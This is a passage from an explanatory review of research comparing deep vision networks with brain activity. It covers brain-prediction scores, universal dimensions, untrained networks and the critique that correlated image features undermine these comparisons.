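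Most dimensions were specific to one network and weren't very similar to brain activity. A few were both highly universal and highly similar to brain activity. Very few were similar to brain activity but specific to one architecture or task, which suggests that the choice of architecture or task matters less for similarity to the brain than many researchers had assumed. The last column shows the correlations after controlling for a component's rank, since universal dimensions could simply be the components with the most variance. This control reduced the correlations considerably but didn't remove them.

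The untrained networks have the highest correlation in the table, so a strong correlation alone doesn't show that networks learned anything relevant to the brain. Random filters applied to the same photographs also produce shared dimensions, because the photographs have regularities that survive almost any filter. Training did, however, make the networks' universal dimensions much more similar to brain activity.

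Training also changed what the universal dimensions represented. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, sports, animals and food. Image similarities computed from these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarities derived from human captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions. In untrained networks, the most universal dimensions mostly reflected coarse patterns of light and dark, and the correlation was 0.05.

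Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, and its similarity to the brain barely changed or rose slightly. They conclude that these similarity scores depend mainly on what networks share. But if deleting nearly all of a network doesn't lower its score, the score provides almost no evidence about whether the deleted part resembles the brain. Chen and Bonner also kept only each feature's strongest response anywhere in the image and discarded its position, so their analysis can't test whether networks and people represent the arrangement of an object's parts in the same way.

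According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, earlier work left it unclear whether the representations that networks share capture concepts such as object categories or simpler properties such as edges and colours. Chen and Bonner's comparison with captions suggests that concepts are at least part of what the shared representations capture.

### What else do the systems share?

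Agreement among networks is weak evidence about natural images or human perception if the networks were built and trained alike. Most vision networks learn from ImageNet or other photographs on the web, most adjust their weights by the same method, and many use the same few designs. Chen and Bonner point out that a set of networks trained to count red pixels would all share a feature that is useless for anything else.

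They varied architecture and task one at a time, and their comparisons make it unlikely that either is the main cause of the agreement. They did not vary the photographs in the main analyses, but in a preliminary one they compared networks of the same design trained on separate collections of objects, complex scenes, faces and places. These networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared ones were again the most similar to human brain activity. This result is the most important one for the argument from agreement, but even these collections have much in common, since people chose the subjects and took the pictures with ordinary cameras.

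*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 models and found that those with very different architectures or training objectives predicted brain activity almost equally well when other factors were held constant. Differences in the training images had the largest and most consistent effect. This supports the view that images matter more than design, but it also implies that networks do not all learn the same representation of the world regardless of their training data.

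Agreement between networks and brains is better evidence than agreement among networks, because brains evolved, are made of different materials, and did not learn from ImageNet. However, researchers make this comparison by showing subjects photographs from the web in a scanner, so it covers only the part of vision used to view such photographs.

### How researchers score a network on brain data

A brain-prediction score measures how well a network's features predict recorded activity. Researchers show people or animals a set of images and record the responses of single neurons or of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can distinguish. They give the same images to the network and record its features. Let xᵢ be the list of features for image i and yᵢ the response of one neuron or voxel. The usual method, ridge regression, finds the weights w that minimise

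Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second keeps the weights small so that the regression doesn't fit noise. The network's own weights do not change. The researchers use w to predict responses to images not used in the fit. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses. Many studies also correct for noise in the recordings, as Ding and colleagues did in mice.

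Testing on new images is essential because a layer may have far more features than the experiment has images. Some combination of features will then reproduce the responses to the first set of images exactly, even if the features are random.

Representational similarity analysis is an alternative that needs no fitted weights. Researchers measure how much the network's responses to each pair of images differ, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences. This is stricter because it keeps the network's features in their original proportions. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* reports that allowing these proportions to change gave networks a 124% better match with the human inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that responds to objects. After training and fitting, all the architectures in that study did equally well.

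In 2014 Yamins and colleagues made predicting brain responses central to this field. They recorded from two late stages of the macaque visual system, V4 and IT, while the animals saw pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. Among thousands of candidate networks, those that categorised objects better also predicted IT responses better. A network optimised only for categorisation accounted for about half of the variance in IT responses that was not due to noise. This suggested that building more accurate object classifiers would also produce better models of the brain.

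### More accurate networks can predict the brain worse

For a few years, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also better at predicting neural responses in macaque inferotemporal cortex (IT). In 2023, Linsley, Serre and colleagues compared many networks, including much newer ones, with recordings from macaque IT and found that the trend had reversed. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they became worse at predicting IT responses.

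To find out why, Linsley and colleagues used recordings that show which parts of a photograph drive the neurons. The networks relied on different parts of the image than IT did, and the mismatch was larger in more accurate networks. The researchers then trained networks to name objects using the regions that people had marked as important. These networks were accurate and predicted IT well, which shows that a network can be both accurate and similar to the brain. But the improvement depended on human judgements, so it doesn't show that photographs and labels alone would have been enough.

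Diaz (2025) found something similar in people. The study tested how well AlexNet and newer models, including DINOv2 and the leaders on Brain-Score, matched brain responses to 72 inanimate objects. No newer model did better than AlexNet in any region of the ventral stream, the pathway from V1 towards IT that supports object recognition, and most did significantly worse. This is a narrow test, but Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of image similarity, where the best classifiers agreed with people less than moderately good ones did.

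These results are a problem for the argument from agreement, because if capable networks and brains were all approaching the same model of reality, more capable networks should be more like brains. Huh and colleagues could reply that their hypothesis concerns networks that are good at many tasks, while ImageNet accuracy depends on narrow skills such as telling dog breeds apart. That reply is reasonable for the results of Linsley and colleagues, but less convincing for DINOv2, whose features work well for many tasks.

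### Untrained networks compared with cortex

In 2025 Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner used networks with random weights to test how much of a brain-prediction score comes from learning. They compared convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. They varied the size of each kind, recorded its features' responses to photographs, and used linear regression to predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people from those responses.

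Untrained convolutional networks became much better predictors when they combined pooling, which reduced the number of positions in each map, with many more features, which made the final layers very wide. Transformers and fully connected networks gained little from extra features. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the untrained convolutional networks came very close to the performance of classic trained ones.

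If a network with random weights can score nearly as well as a trained one, learning from photographs adds little to the score. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the same features as the brain.

The untrained networks' scores still depend partly on images. The regression learns from the brain's responses to many photographs, and a very wide random layer gives it a huge number of features to combine, so some of what looks like a property of the architecture may be learning in the regression. The architecture also contains assumptions about images, which engineers put in by hand, as the designers of MP3 did for audio. They use small filters because nearby pixels are related, and they repeat each filter across the image because an object can appear anywhere.

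*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) uses representational similarity analysis, which avoids fitted weights, to compare an untrained network with networks trained on CIFAR-10 by several learning rules. The untrained network matched activity in human V1 better than the one trained by backpropagation, the standard method, even though its classification accuracy was 10%, the level expected from guessing, and the trained network's was 75%. In IT, the networks could not be distinguished. But the untrained network's correlation with V1 was only 0.053, and all the networks left nearly everything about V1's responses unexplained, so their ranking matters little. The trained networks had also learned from tiny images and were then shown much larger ones, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

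### A hierarchy built from image statistics

Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026), in *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, asked how much a network could achieve by learning only the statistics of photographs. The network used no labels and no backpropagation, the usual training method, which passes errors from the output back through every layer.

The network has 11 layers. Each begins with nine fixed filters, eight that respond to edges at different orientations and one that keeps the coarse brightness. These filters multiply the number of feature maps by nine. The program then averages each map over the whole image, calculates how the averages vary together across photographs, and finds their principal components. The leading components become the weights that combine the maps into a smaller set for the next layer. The program computes each layer's weights once, from that layer's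 inputs, and then keeps them fixed.

The principal components here only determine how to combine the outputs of existing edge filters, so it doesn't matter that principal components of raw pixels are poor models of V1 cells. Using principal components follows Hermundstad and colleagues' version of efficient coding, in which the cortex gives most resources to the patterns that vary most.

After learning from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the early layers responded to edges and colours, and the later ones to textures, shapes and some kinds of object. To test whether people could recognise these features, Passi and colleagues selected the images that activated a final-layer feature most and least. Participants saw a group of 24 images from one extreme and chose which of two other groups it resembled, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

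| Network | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on a million photographs with labels | 96% |
| Image statistics in every layer, 10,000 photographs | 87% |
| Untrained | 68% |
| Image statistics in the last layer only | 60% |

The untrained network beat guessing by 18 percentage points. Image statistics added 19 more, and labels together with a hundred times as many photographs added another 9. By this measure, the untrained design and the statistics of unlabelled photographs each account for about two-fifths of the fully trained network's advantage over guessing. Principal components on top of random layers did worse than no learning (last row), which shows that learning has to happen in every layer. Participants were also faster with the features that varied most across photographs (ρ = 0.37), as this version of efficient coding predicts.

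Passi and colleagues then predicted activity in the higher ventral stream of eight people. For each person, they fitted the regression on about 9,000 photographs and tested it on about 1,000 others. A network that had learned the statistics of 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet category, predicted brain activity substantially better than the same network with random weights. Further training with the labels of those 1,000 photographs improved the later layers' predictions, and the network then did clearly better than one that had used the labels from the start. This advantage disappeared with 10,000 training photographs.

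Random networks do well in Kazemian and colleagues' study but fall well short in Passi and colleagues'. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of features. Kazemian and colleagues made their random networks extremely wide, while Passi and colleagues' layers have at most 512 features after compression. A small random network gives the regression fewer features to use, so learning makes more difference. The share of a brain-prediction score attributable to images therefore depends on the untrained network chosen for comparison. The experiment with human participants is more informative because the features were not fitted to anyone's responses before people saw them.

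The design still limits what Passi and colleagues can conclude about images. They built in edge filters like those of V1, so the network didn't learn that stage from photographs. They also didn't train a version on scrambled photographs with the same power spectrum, or on artificial textures. If that version's features were equally recognisable, the gain would come from the learning procedure and not from anything specific to natural scenes. They did shuffle the learned weights within each component, which removed the advantage in learning to classify objects, so that advantage depends on the particular combinations of weights and not just their range.

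### Do the scores show which features matter?

All of these studies treat a good prediction as a sign of similar features. In 2023 Bowers and colleagues argued that this inference is unsound. Brain-prediction studies usually use a varied set of photographs and report how much of the brain's response a network predicts. They don't change one image property while keeping the others constant, so they can't show which features produced the prediction.

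Testing on new images from the same collection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's shape, a network represents only texture, and shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 across the photographs. The texture feature then predicts the neuron's response with a correlation of 0.9, even on new photographs from the same collection. On pictures where texture and shape vary independently, such as cats with elephant skin, the correlation falls to zero.

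Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with representational similarity analysis in 2022. They added a small patch to each photograph that revealed the photograph's category, and positioned the patches so that categories with more similar representations in IT had patches closer together. Networks trained on these pictures learned to classify them by the patch. Their representations matched IT about as well as those of networks trained on ordinary photographs, although nobody thinks IT recognises objects by such patches.

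Bowers and colleagues argued that the vision networks they reviewed are not good models of human object recognition, let alone the best available, whatever their brain scores. Their evidence came from psychological experiments that change one property at a time. People recognise objects mainly by shape, are sensitive to the relations between an object's parts, and can judge whether two unfamiliar shapes are the same. The networks did poorly on tests of these abilities and on many other tests, including some of the texture experiments by Geirhos and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues.

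DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues replied that a model of vision has to accept any image and predict how neurons and people will respond to it. Most psychological theories describe the result of one kind of experiment and can't process a photograph. Researchers can compare models on a shared set of tests and add psychological experiments to it. DiCarlo and colleagues defend the use of networks well, but they concede that the tests need controlled experiments as well as varied photographs.

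Golan, Kriegeskorte and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis. When one network fails, researchers can reject its architecture, training images or objective and try another. Results on texture and shape support this view, since some newer networks pass tests that ImageNet classifiers failed. In 2020, Golan and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for the problem of correlated features. They synthesised images on which two networks give different answers, then asked people to judge them. Such images break the correlations that let a wrong model predict well.

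A third reply comes from experiments that use a network to control neurons. In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo synthesised images to drive sites in macaque V4, and many of the sites responded more strongly than they had to any natural photograph in the study. Ding and colleagues got a similar result in mice. A network that had learned only a correlate of what the neurons respond to could easily fail this test, because a synthetic image can contain the correlate without the real cause. Success is therefore considerably better evidence than a high score on new photographs. But the results apply only to the neurons and models in each experiment, and they test whether the fitted model predicts strong responses correctly, not whether the network does the same computation as the brain.

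In reply to these and other comments, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks will have an important role in modelling human vision, and noted that nearly everyone now accepted a role for psychological experiments, but they did not withdraw their central criticism. Calling networks a language for hypotheses doesn't justify the claim that existing networks are the best models of human vision, because that claim is about particular networks and rests largely on scores that can't be used to identify the features that produced them. In 2024 members of the group released MindSet: Vision, a collection of images based on 30 psychological findings, so that anyone who builds a network can run the controlled experiments on it.

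The same criticism applies to agreement between networks. Huh and colleagues' nearest-neighbour comparisons and Chen and Bonner's universal dimensions both come from ordinary photographs, in which beaches, sand, blue light and holidaymakers occur together. Two networks can agree that two beach photographs are similar while one relies on the texture of the sand and the other on the shape of the shoreline. Repeating both analyses on images that separate these properties would show whether the networks use the same features or agree only because different features occur together in the photographs.
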